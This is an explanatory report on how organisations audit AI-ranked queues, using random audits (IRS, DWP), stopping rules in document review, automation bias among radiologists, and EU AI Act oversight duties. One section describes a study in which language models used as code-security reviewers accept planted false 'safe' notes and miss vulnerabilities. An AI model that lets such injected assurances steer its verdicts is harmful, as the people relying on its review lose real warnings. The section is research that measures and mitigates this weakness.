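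Sampling by type helps when a type is uncommon. If a newly installed detector produces 10 of the 920 alerts, purely random draws will include one of them only about once every five rounds. Reserving one draw a round for that detector would give the team 20 examples after 20 rounds instead of about four.

### Random audits at a tax agency

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has for years run random audits alongside risk-based ones. The agency's National Research Program divides taxpayers into groups by income and the credits they claim, then draws about 15,000 tax returns a year at random from those groups. Auditors check these returns almost line by line. In its far more numerous "operational" audits, the IRS looks for unpaid tax and checks only particular items.

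The IRS uses random audits to estimate the "tax gap" from misreported income and to train a scoring formula that helps it choose operational audits. It does not train the formula on the results of those operational audits, so the formula's choices don't feed back into its training data.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, asked whether a single set of audits could both collect money and measure the gap. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, because the true result was known for every return. Each simulated year, a model could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. The table shows four ways of choosing.

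| How the 600 returns were chosen | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Bias in the estimated average | Scatter of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6m | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with about a tenth at random | $41.3m | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random within risk bands, weighted by 1/*p* | $40.5m | 38% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

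Auditing the cases with the highest predicted underpayments brought in more than three times as much money as auditing at random, but it biased the estimate of average underpayment by 16 per cent. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random removed more than half of that bias. Revenue was about 5 per cent lower, a difference small enough to be due to luck.

The fourth method takes more returns from the riskier bands but gives every band a known chance of selection, so it can use inverse-probability weighting. It almost eliminated the bias and lost little revenue. But its estimates varied so much that a single one would typically have been further from the truth than the biased estimates. The typical error, combining bias and scatter, was about 25 per cent for the weighted method, 19 per cent for selecting the highest predicted amounts and 10 per cent for the mixture with a tenth chosen at random.

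Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates that are not guaranteed to be unbiased unacceptable for many public purposes. Their reason is sound for an agency that reports every year, because averaging over the years reduces random error but not bias. An organisation that only wants a warning when its system starts to fail might reasonably prefer the mixture.

### What the random audits revealed

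*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 random audits to avoid the selective labels problem. It studied people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. The IRS audited an estimated 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of the others, although it does not record race and largely automates the selection. The researchers inferred race from names and neighbourhoods.

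The random audits make it possible to work out whom the IRS would have picked if it had known how much tax each claimant had underreported. With the same total number of audits, it would have audited 0.74 per cent of Black claimants and 1.63 per cent of other claimants, which reverses the disparity.

Most of the explanation is the type of error the system targeted. Its main programme for these claimants focused on credits they were not entitled to, often because of mistakes about which children they could claim. The largest underpayments came from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. A perfect search for total underpayment would have found an average of $22,578 per audit, compared with $9,595 for a perfect search for overclaimed credits.

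Staff could not have corrected this by overriding individual selections. Most returns picked for overclaimed credits probably contained errors, so each selection would have looked right. The IRS also had a practical reason for its choice, since auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants.

Random selection is only useful if the agency keeps good records of it. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the IRS has piloted AI to select returns within the National Research Program itself, without fully documenting the models. Analysts cannot calculate a return's weight unless they can reconstruct its chance of selection. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that staff cuts had left the IRS short of people with the skills to support its AI tools.

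### A control group that staff can't recognise

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mixes random and risk-based checks in one queue. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model scores each request for fraud risk, and staff review the high-scoring requests along with a random control group. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff see no risk rating and don't know that the model made the referral. People tend to examine a case less carefully when software has marked it as safe, but these staff have no reason to treat the random cases that way.

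In 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud as the random sample. On its own, that ratio doesn't show how much fraud the model misses. If the control group represents all requests, the share of all fraud that falls among the flagged requests is

$$3 \times \text{share of requests flagged}$$

A model that flags 1 per cent of requests would therefore catch about 3 per cent of the fraud, and one that flags 20 per cent would catch about 60 per cent. DWP withholds the number of requests flagged and the fraud rates in the two groups, presumably to avoid helping fraudsters.

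The department's estimate of fraud and error on advances in 2024/25 is wide, ranging from £0 to £60 million out of £0.8 billion paid. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests.

The control group could also improve the department's fairness checks. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the tool, reports that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but that staff rejected the same proportion of flagged requests from each. For some age groups, the model flagged more people and was right less often. DWP decided to retrain it.

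These comparisons use only flagged requests, so they can't show whether the model misses more fraud in one group than in another. Breaking down the control group's results in the same way would help to answer that, if the control group is large enough. The same breakdown would be useful for another model, which the department was testing in November 2026 to choose Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

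### How long should an organisation keep exploring?

Organisations can open low-scored cases to improve the ranking as well as to measure it. Researchers call this exploration: the organisation opens some unpromising cases to learn from their outcomes. It gives up some immediate results for better ones later, so how much to explore depends partly on how much it values future results.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) models a simplified lender whose applicants all look alike. The lender gains 1 − *c* when a borrower repays, loses *c* when a borrower defaults, and neither gains nor learns anything when it refuses a loan. If it knew the repayment rate, it would lend whenever the rate was above *c*, but it has to estimate the rate from the loans it has made.

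If the lender discounts future gains, the best policy is to be lenient at first and become stricter. Early on it should lend even when its estimate is somewhat below *c*, because one more outcome could change many later decisions. As evidence accumulates, the minimum acceptable estimate rises towards *c*. Once the estimate falls below the minimum, the lender stops lending and never starts again, because it gets no new outcomes.

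In an invented example, nobody has ever opened a certain type of alert. The team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that half of these alerts are attacks, and a 90 per cent chance that none are. Opening an alert takes 1 unit of effort, finding an attack is worth 5 units, and about 100 more alerts of this type will arrive. The first alert has a 5 per cent chance of being an attack, so opening it loses 0.75 units on average. But if it is an attack, the team will know that the next 100 are worth opening, at an average net gain of 1.5 units each, or 150 in total. A 5 per cent chance of gaining 150 units is worth 7.5 units on average, far more than the expected loss.

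Each harmless alert of a given type roughly halves the chance that the type is dangerous. After four harmless alerts the chance is below 1 per cent, so a fifth alert is not worth opening. Stopping there is the best policy on average, but if half the alerts of this type are attacks, the first four will all be harmless one time in 16, and the team will then ignore this dangerous type for good.

Wei finds a different answer if the lender cares only about its average gain over an unlimited future, with no discounting. The lender should then never reduce the chance of lending to zero, because wrongly giving up lowers that average, while a finite number of bad loans doesn't affect it.

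Both results assume a fixed repayment rate, but attackers and fraudsters change their methods, so old evidence that a type of case is harmless gradually loses its value. This seems a good reason for most organisations to keep exploring a little, even if they discount the future. Wei also cites Kilbertus and colleagues, who show that when applicants differ from one another, learning from a fixed cut-off can leave later policies permanently worse than they need be, and that giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval avoids this.

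Random cases are an inefficient way to train a model when problems are rare, because nearly all of them are harmless. In their fraud simulation, Weerts and colleagues used 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the daily checks for exploration. At a low rate, random selection balanced alerts between men and women better but did not make the model more accurate. Selecting the transactions the model was least certain about corrected the records faster and reduced the differences in error rates.

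These are preliminary results from one artificial data set. Uncertainty sampling also misses cases where the model is confidently wrong, such as an unfamiliar attack that it confidently gives a very low score. A team with 20 spare slots might therefore use some for uncertain cases, to improve the model, and fill the rest at random, to check whether it has improved.

### The discarded pile in document review

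Lawyers and medical researchers who stop reading partway through a ranked list of documents have to decide whether the rest is safe to discard. They usually check by reading a random sample of it. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents in the discarded pile the elusion rate.

A team can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. Suppose it has found 900 relevant documents and plans to discard 80,000 others. It reads 1,500 of those at random and finds 3 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.2 per cent. That rate implies 160 relevant documents among the 80,000, but because the estimate rests on only 3 documents, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 470. The team may therefore have found anywhere from 66 to 96 per cent of the relevant documents.

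The pile may still contain relevant documents even if the sample contains none. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance that *n* random draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a sample of 1,500 contains none, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 1 in 500 documents in the pile are relevant, which in this example could still mean up to about 160 documents.

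Many stopping rules have weaker support. A reviewer might stop after 50 irrelevant papers in a row, but those 50 came in ranked order, so they are not a random sample of what is left. Relevant papers that use unusual vocabulary may all be at the bottom. A team that draws a new sample every day and stops as soon as one passes also raises its risk of stopping too early. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one of ten does so is up to 40 per cent.

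One rule avoids these problems by starting with the random sample. Reviewers read papers at random until they have found ten relevant ones, but don't give these results to the software. They then work through the ranked list until all ten have turned up again. If the list had so far produced only 70 per cent of the relevant papers, the chance that these included all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. But if only one paper in a hundred is relevant, reviewers have to read about 1,000 at random to find the first ten.

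NICE asks its reviewers to agree any stopping threshold in advance and document it. They should consider how the rate of finding relevant papers has changed, how many studies they expect in total and, if they took a random sample before the ranking began, how many of those papers were relevant. NICE also has a second reviewer screen 10 per cent of the papers without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. This is a useful check on human mistakes, but it can't cover papers that nobody has read. For those, NICE relies partly on committee members and stakeholders to point out missing studies.

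### Objections to random audits

Random audits use review capacity that could have gone to likelier cases. Over 20 rounds, the security team gives up catching about 54 attacks to estimate how many it misses. That is a large loss if nothing changes as a result. But if the audit leads to a better ranking that finds even half of the 8 unfamiliar attacks in the unread pile, the team makes up the loss in about 14 rounds.

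The loss is usually smaller than the share of capacity given to random draws, because these replace the least promising cases that staff would otherwise have read. The security team gives a fifth of its slots to random draws and loses about 9 per cent of its finds. In the IRS simulation, making a tenth of the audits random reduced revenue by about a twentieth. An organisation could reduce the loss further by making random draws only in occasional rounds, although it would then notice a new blind spot later.

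Random audits hardly work for very rare problems. If 1 unread alert in 10,000 is an attack, checking 400 unread alerts at random gives only a 4 per cent chance of finding one. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 random checks that found no attacks. A security team can instead plant simulated attacks and count how many reach the top of the queue, but this tests only the kinds of attack somebody thought of.

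A more serious objection is that random tax audits burden taxpayers who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation, more than half of the random audits found little or nothing. Elzayn and colleagues point out that the IRS typically freezes low-income taxpayers' refunds during an audit, and that being audited can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

Random checks burden innocent people, but so do risk-based checks, which may burden some groups far more than others. Random selection spreads the burden without implying suspicion. It can also affect a small share of people, since 15,000 research audits among roughly 150 million returns is about one return in 10,000 each year. Many checks are much lighter than a tax audit. When DWP's model flagged a request and staff then approved it, the median delay in payment was one day.

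The case for random checks is much weaker where the check itself can do harm. Few people would accept child-protection investigators visiting families at random, and a court can't detain or release defendants by lottery. Organisations in these fields can sometimes find a substitute, such as the hospital records in the Colorado trial or the differences between judges in the bail study. A child-protection agency could also have a second person review a random sample of the calls it screened out, without contacting the families.

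Finally, an audit underestimates the number of missed cases if its reviewers fail to recognise some of them. If they recognise half of the real alerts in their sample, the team will estimate 7 missed alerts instead of 14. A random audit by mammogram readers like those in the experiment by Taib and colleagues could therefore seriously underestimate how many cancers the software misses. The IRS adjusts its estimates for misreporting that auditors fail to detect, and Henderson and colleagues note that even line-by-line audits may give an inaccurate picture of high earners.

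False alarms can raise the estimate, and a few are enough to distort it when real cases are rare. If reviewers wrongly classify 1 per cent of harmless alerts as attacks, 400 draws will produce about 4 false finds in addition to the 6 real ones. The estimate then rises from 14 missed alerts a round to about 23. A second, independent review of every apparent find would remove most of this error with little work, since there are only about ten to check. Finding the real cases that reviewers overlooked takes more work, because a second person would have to reread the other 390.

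## Which working arrangements make human override useful?

An organisation can use an audit to count the problems its reviewers overlook, but it then has to find a way to help the reviewers catch more of them. Researchers have tested changes to what reviewers see and when they see it. Rules on who may override and how fast people must work may matter as much, but most of the evidence on these rules comes from single cases.

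### Searching before the marks appear

Reviewers can search a case before they see the software's marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with 20 students she had trained to recognise cancers on mammograms. Each student read 1,000 images by searching first and 1,000 with the marks showing from the start. One image in ten contained a cancer. As in her earlier experiment with colleagues, 60 per cent of the cancers had a correct mark, and the rest had a misplaced mark or none.

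When the students searched the images before seeing the marks, they missed 21 per cent of the cancers, compared with 29 per cent when they saw the marks immediately, and they raised no more false alarms. The improvement came mainly from images with a mark in the wrong place, with no clear difference for cancers that had no mark. However, searching first increased misses of correctly marked cancers from 6 to 11 per cent, perhaps because the students were reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

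That rise matters a great deal if the software is accurate. Suppose it correctly marks 95 cancers out of 100. At the students' rates, people who search first would miss almost five more of those 95. To make up for this, they would have to find nearly all of the other five, so searching first would probably do more harm than good. People might treat more reliable marks differently, but on this evidence searching first suits software that often marks the wrong place.

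The students took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and half a second over their second, so they almost certainly did not search the image again once the marks appeared. Radiologists take much longer. They may also search less carefully if they know that marks will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which the first search covered less of the image among people who expected marks to follow than among people who had no software.

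In a separate experiment, Kunar let students decide after each answer whether to see the marks. The students asked for them on only 34 per cent of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32 per cent compared with 26) but raised fewer false alarms (17 per cent compared with 30). Many students were probably rushing, since Kunar discarded 14 per cent of the answers, nearly all because they came within a fifth of a second. Radiologists might ask for the marks more often, but a hospital can't assume they will ask when they need them.

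If the software has also sorted the worklist, the order reveals some of its ratings even when its marks are hidden. A radiologist near the end of a ranked list knows that the software rated the remaining scans as normal. To get an independent first opinion, the hospital would have to mix some low-scoring scans in with the others, much as Britain's benefits department mixes random cases in with the flagged ones.

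### Warnings and explanations

Warning people that software makes mistakes is easy, but the effect depends on how strong the warning is. In later experiments with the same kind of mammogram task, a sentence saying that the software's marks could cause people to miss cancers made no difference. Other volunteers, who were told that the marks were often wrong and to ignore them, raised fewer false alarms than volunteers whose instructions praised the marks and asked people to use them.

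The strong warning also reduced misses where the mark was in the wrong place when half of the images contained a cancer, but not when one in ten did. It did not help with unmarked cancers at either rate. The comparison group had been encouraged to rely on the marks, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify invented tissue samples with the help of an AI system that made systematic mistakes. People who had read that the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than people who had read the equivalent statement that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But even with a warning, people who used the AI made more errors than people who worked without it.

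It made no significant difference whether the system wrongly called samples diseased or wrongly called them healthy. This is mildly encouraging for items wrongly scored low, but the system gave an explicit recommendation on every sample, and a missing mark is easier to overlook than an explicit "healthy".

Explanations are another popular remedy, and the most encouraging result comes from a very small study. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers secretly changed 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before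 deciding, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 decisions, compared with 32 of 180 when they also had heatmaps.

There are several reasons to doubt that explanations would halve automation bias in practice:

- Only six people made these decisions, with two at each level of experience, so the 180 decisions contain much less independent evidence than the number suggests.
- The heatmaps came in the last round, when the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice.
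- After statistical adjustment, the researchers report an odds ratio of 0.56. That would mean a fall from 36 to about 24 per cent, while the raw counts show a fall to 18.
- The researchers altered the ratings on purpose. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered result, they may have given the change away. When a real system makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis.

The study also gives little support for having radiologists rate a case before they see the AI's rating. When they did this, they still changed a correct rating to match a wrong AI rating in 61 of 180 cases without heatmaps, almost as often as they followed a wrong rating shown at the outset. The researchers nevertheless recommend an unaided first reading, which would at least record the radiologist's own judgement.

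A larger study found that explanations helped much less. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists randomly assigned to groups. Each radiologist could consult 30 suggestions, 8 of which were wrong (4 too high and 4 too low). Some radiologists could open only the suggestion, others could also open a heatmap, and others could see the features behind the suggestion as well. All groups tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong. Videos about the pitfalls of AI also had little effect.

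A senior radiologist drew that study's heatmaps by hand, so it did not test real explanations either. But it had 15 times as many readers and random assignment, which makes it the better guide. Vicente and Matute also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to the joint performance of people and AI.

Heatmaps seem especially unlikely to help people find problems the software has missed. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues warn that a heatmap can draw attention to an area the software wrongly considered important, which makes people more likely to overlook the right one.

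### Rules, records and time

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), guidance on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a means to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, the authority to override it and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for the working rules that would meet them varies a good deal.

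Some evidence suggests that **access to the original case** makes override more useful. Hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low, and they could open the family records that the faulty software had misread. Nobody has compared them with staff who saw only a score, so we don't know how much the access contributed. People may also fail to use the access they have, as when the students in Skitka's experiment neglected their gauges.

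The evidence on **approval requirements** is only indirect, because no study described here varied them. Allegheny required staff to get a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag, which may help to explain why they corrected low scores better than high ones. Requiring approval may be reasonable where most overrides are bad, as they seem to have been among bail judges. But an approver who can't tell good overrides from bad ones will reduce both.

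Between 2014 and 2019, software at Poland's employment service sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to override. The case shows that staff can have a formal right to override that they cannot use in practice. EDPS does not say how many people were put in the wrong category.

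The case for **recording reasons** rests mostly on argument. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch argues that people who feel accountable for their decisions show less automation bias, and some earlier research supports this. But recording a reason doesn't necessarily make people feel accountable, because they can pick a stock phrase from a menu without thinking.

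Records can at least help an organisation understand why people change their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised a reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, some said the output had shown them something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital could use this distinction to separate people who looked again from people who merely felt reassured. But the record would not show cases where a missing flag reassured someone and they revised nothing.

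**Throughput targets** have strong case evidence against them, although experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued. Such targets reward staff for agreeing with the software as well as for working quickly.

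Staff tend to adopt their organisation's aims even when they have no target to meet. EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and colleagues in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with or without AI recommendations. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. More time would not necessarily change which recommendations such staff override.

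### A second pair of eyes

A second human reader is one of the few measures that can help with unflagged cases as well as wrong flags. Kunar cites a 2021 experiment by her and her colleagues in which two people who searched the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one. Pairs who searched together became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Searching separately helped by offsetting people's tendency to demand more evidence before reporting a cancer when cancers are rare.

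EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions and prefers independent assessments where the first opinion might influence the second. The drawback is that a team can review fewer cases. A security team that reads 100 alerts a day could read only 50 if two analysts had to read each one.

EDPS also suggests copying a technique from airport security, where software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted each one. A hospital could add scans with known abnormalities that the software has not flagged to the bottom of its worklist. This would make abnormalities less rare there, give radiologists feedback they normally lack and measure how often they catch the software's misses. EDPS reports no test of whether such inserts improve the detection of real abnormalities, and they would take some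 reading time.

### Using a language model as the second reviewer

A language model could read far more cases than any person, including those that staff never reach. Some companies already use one to sort warnings from programs that search software for security flaws. It is unclear whether a model would check another system's output more critically than people do.

Liu and Gao tested this on computer code in *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026). They used 916 pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable version and the version a programmer later fixed. A model used notes from an analysis program to help judge whether a function was safe. Liu and Gao compared true notes with two kinds of false ones about the same operations. A false assurance was a note that vulnerable code contained a safety check when it did not, and a false alarm was a note that fixed code lacked a check when it had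 one. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations.

The table gives the results for the four configurations they examined first.

| Correct verdicts | Vulnerable code, true notes | Vulnerable code, false assurance | Fixed code, true notes | Fixed code, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
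| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances led two of the models to miss more vulnerabilities, although the result for deepseek-v4-pro rests on only 29 functions. False alarms did not reduce accuracy in any of the four models, and often improved it because the model looked for the missing check and found it. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances.

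Liu and Gao then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven other models. For each kind of false note, they measured how far it moved verdicts in the direction it claimed, compared with true notes:

$$A = \big[P(\text{safe}\mid\text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe}\mid\text{true notes})\big] - \big[P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{true notes})\big]$$

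The first bracket uses vulnerable code and the second uses fixed code. If a model follows both kinds of false note equally, *A* is zero. The average *A* was 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and *A* was positive for six of the seven models. The largest drop in detecting vulnerable code was 19 percentage points.

The models could often have spotted the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. So the main problem was that it had not checked, much like people who stop searching when software has marked nothing. But it also wrongly rejected 45 per cent of the true concerns, so a company that used it to dismiss warnings could miss many real ones.

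Telling a model to be careful did not reliably help. When the model was given false assurances, an instruction to treat assurances as unverified claims raised its accuracy from 64 to 82 per cent on the functions used to choose the instruction. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38 to 45 per cent, which could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note made no difference. Asking the model for a verdict before it saw the notes did little against false assurances.

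Checking the claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when it was given false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could be due to chance. The extra step doubles the number of times the company has to run the model.

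These results may not apply to the strongest models, because all 11 configurations came from four Chinese developers and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The notes were also invented, and each model saw a single function without the surrounding program. Still, Liu and Gao cite a study by Shahriar and colleagues in which background cues, including a label saying that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable, affected all eight models tested. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should therefore probably not show the model the ranking system's score.

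Even an independent model would create work for people. Suppose one screens the 900 unread alerts in the earlier invented example and flags half of the 11 real ones and 5 per cent of the rest. It would pass on about 5 real alerts and 44 false ones. Staff would find far more attacks among these than in 50 random draws, but reading them would take half of their 100 slots. They would still need random audits to find out what both systems had missed.

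### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop a system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and can disregard, override or reverse its output. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on automated output, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names.

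These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as some in criminal justice and asylum. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would normally include software that ranks medical scans. A company's tool for ranking its own security alerts probably falls into neither group.

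Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act places its specific duty about automation bias only on providers, and not on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers must make awareness of the bias possible, for example with an on-screen warning, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the deployer sets the workload and targets. The Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence.

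The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a court or regulator would need to know the right decision, which is often unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people use AI. The evidence about warnings suggests that awareness alone is only a modest safeguard against over-reliance.

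A right to override also does little for cases that a cut-off has removed from the queue. The Act says overseers must be able to monitor a system for anomalies, which a regulator could read as a reason to check low-scoring cases too. EDPS more explicitly recommends checking representative samples when a system makes too many decisions for people to review them all, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It adds that such checks often come too late for the people affected. EDPS says its guidance is not a legal interpretation, so it doesn't settle what Article 14 requires.

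### Does oversight only move the blame?

A formal duty of oversight can leave decisions unchanged while giving an organisation someone to blame for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) compares this to aviation, where the phrase "pilot error" often hides poor training or badly designed controls. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which she called "an impossible task". With a ranked queue, a manager could blame an analyst for missing an attack among the alerts that the analyst had no time to open.

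Oversight can also make an organisation less careful about the software. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers had assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system.

EDPS replies that oversight should be one safeguard among several, and that investigators should examine the whole system after a failure. They should ask why so many alerts reached one controller before asking why the controller missed one. This is good advice, but organisations may ignore it when they have a reason to.

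The results from child protection are a stronger reply. Human judgement was more than a formality in the Colorado trial, where staff who were free to depart from the score did at least about as well as the score alone would have. An organisation can test whether the same is true of its own reviewers by giving them cases it knows the system got wrong, including some the system scored low, and counting how many they correct. Without such a test, it has little basis for telling the public that human review makes the system safe, or for blaming a reviewer when the system proves unsafe.
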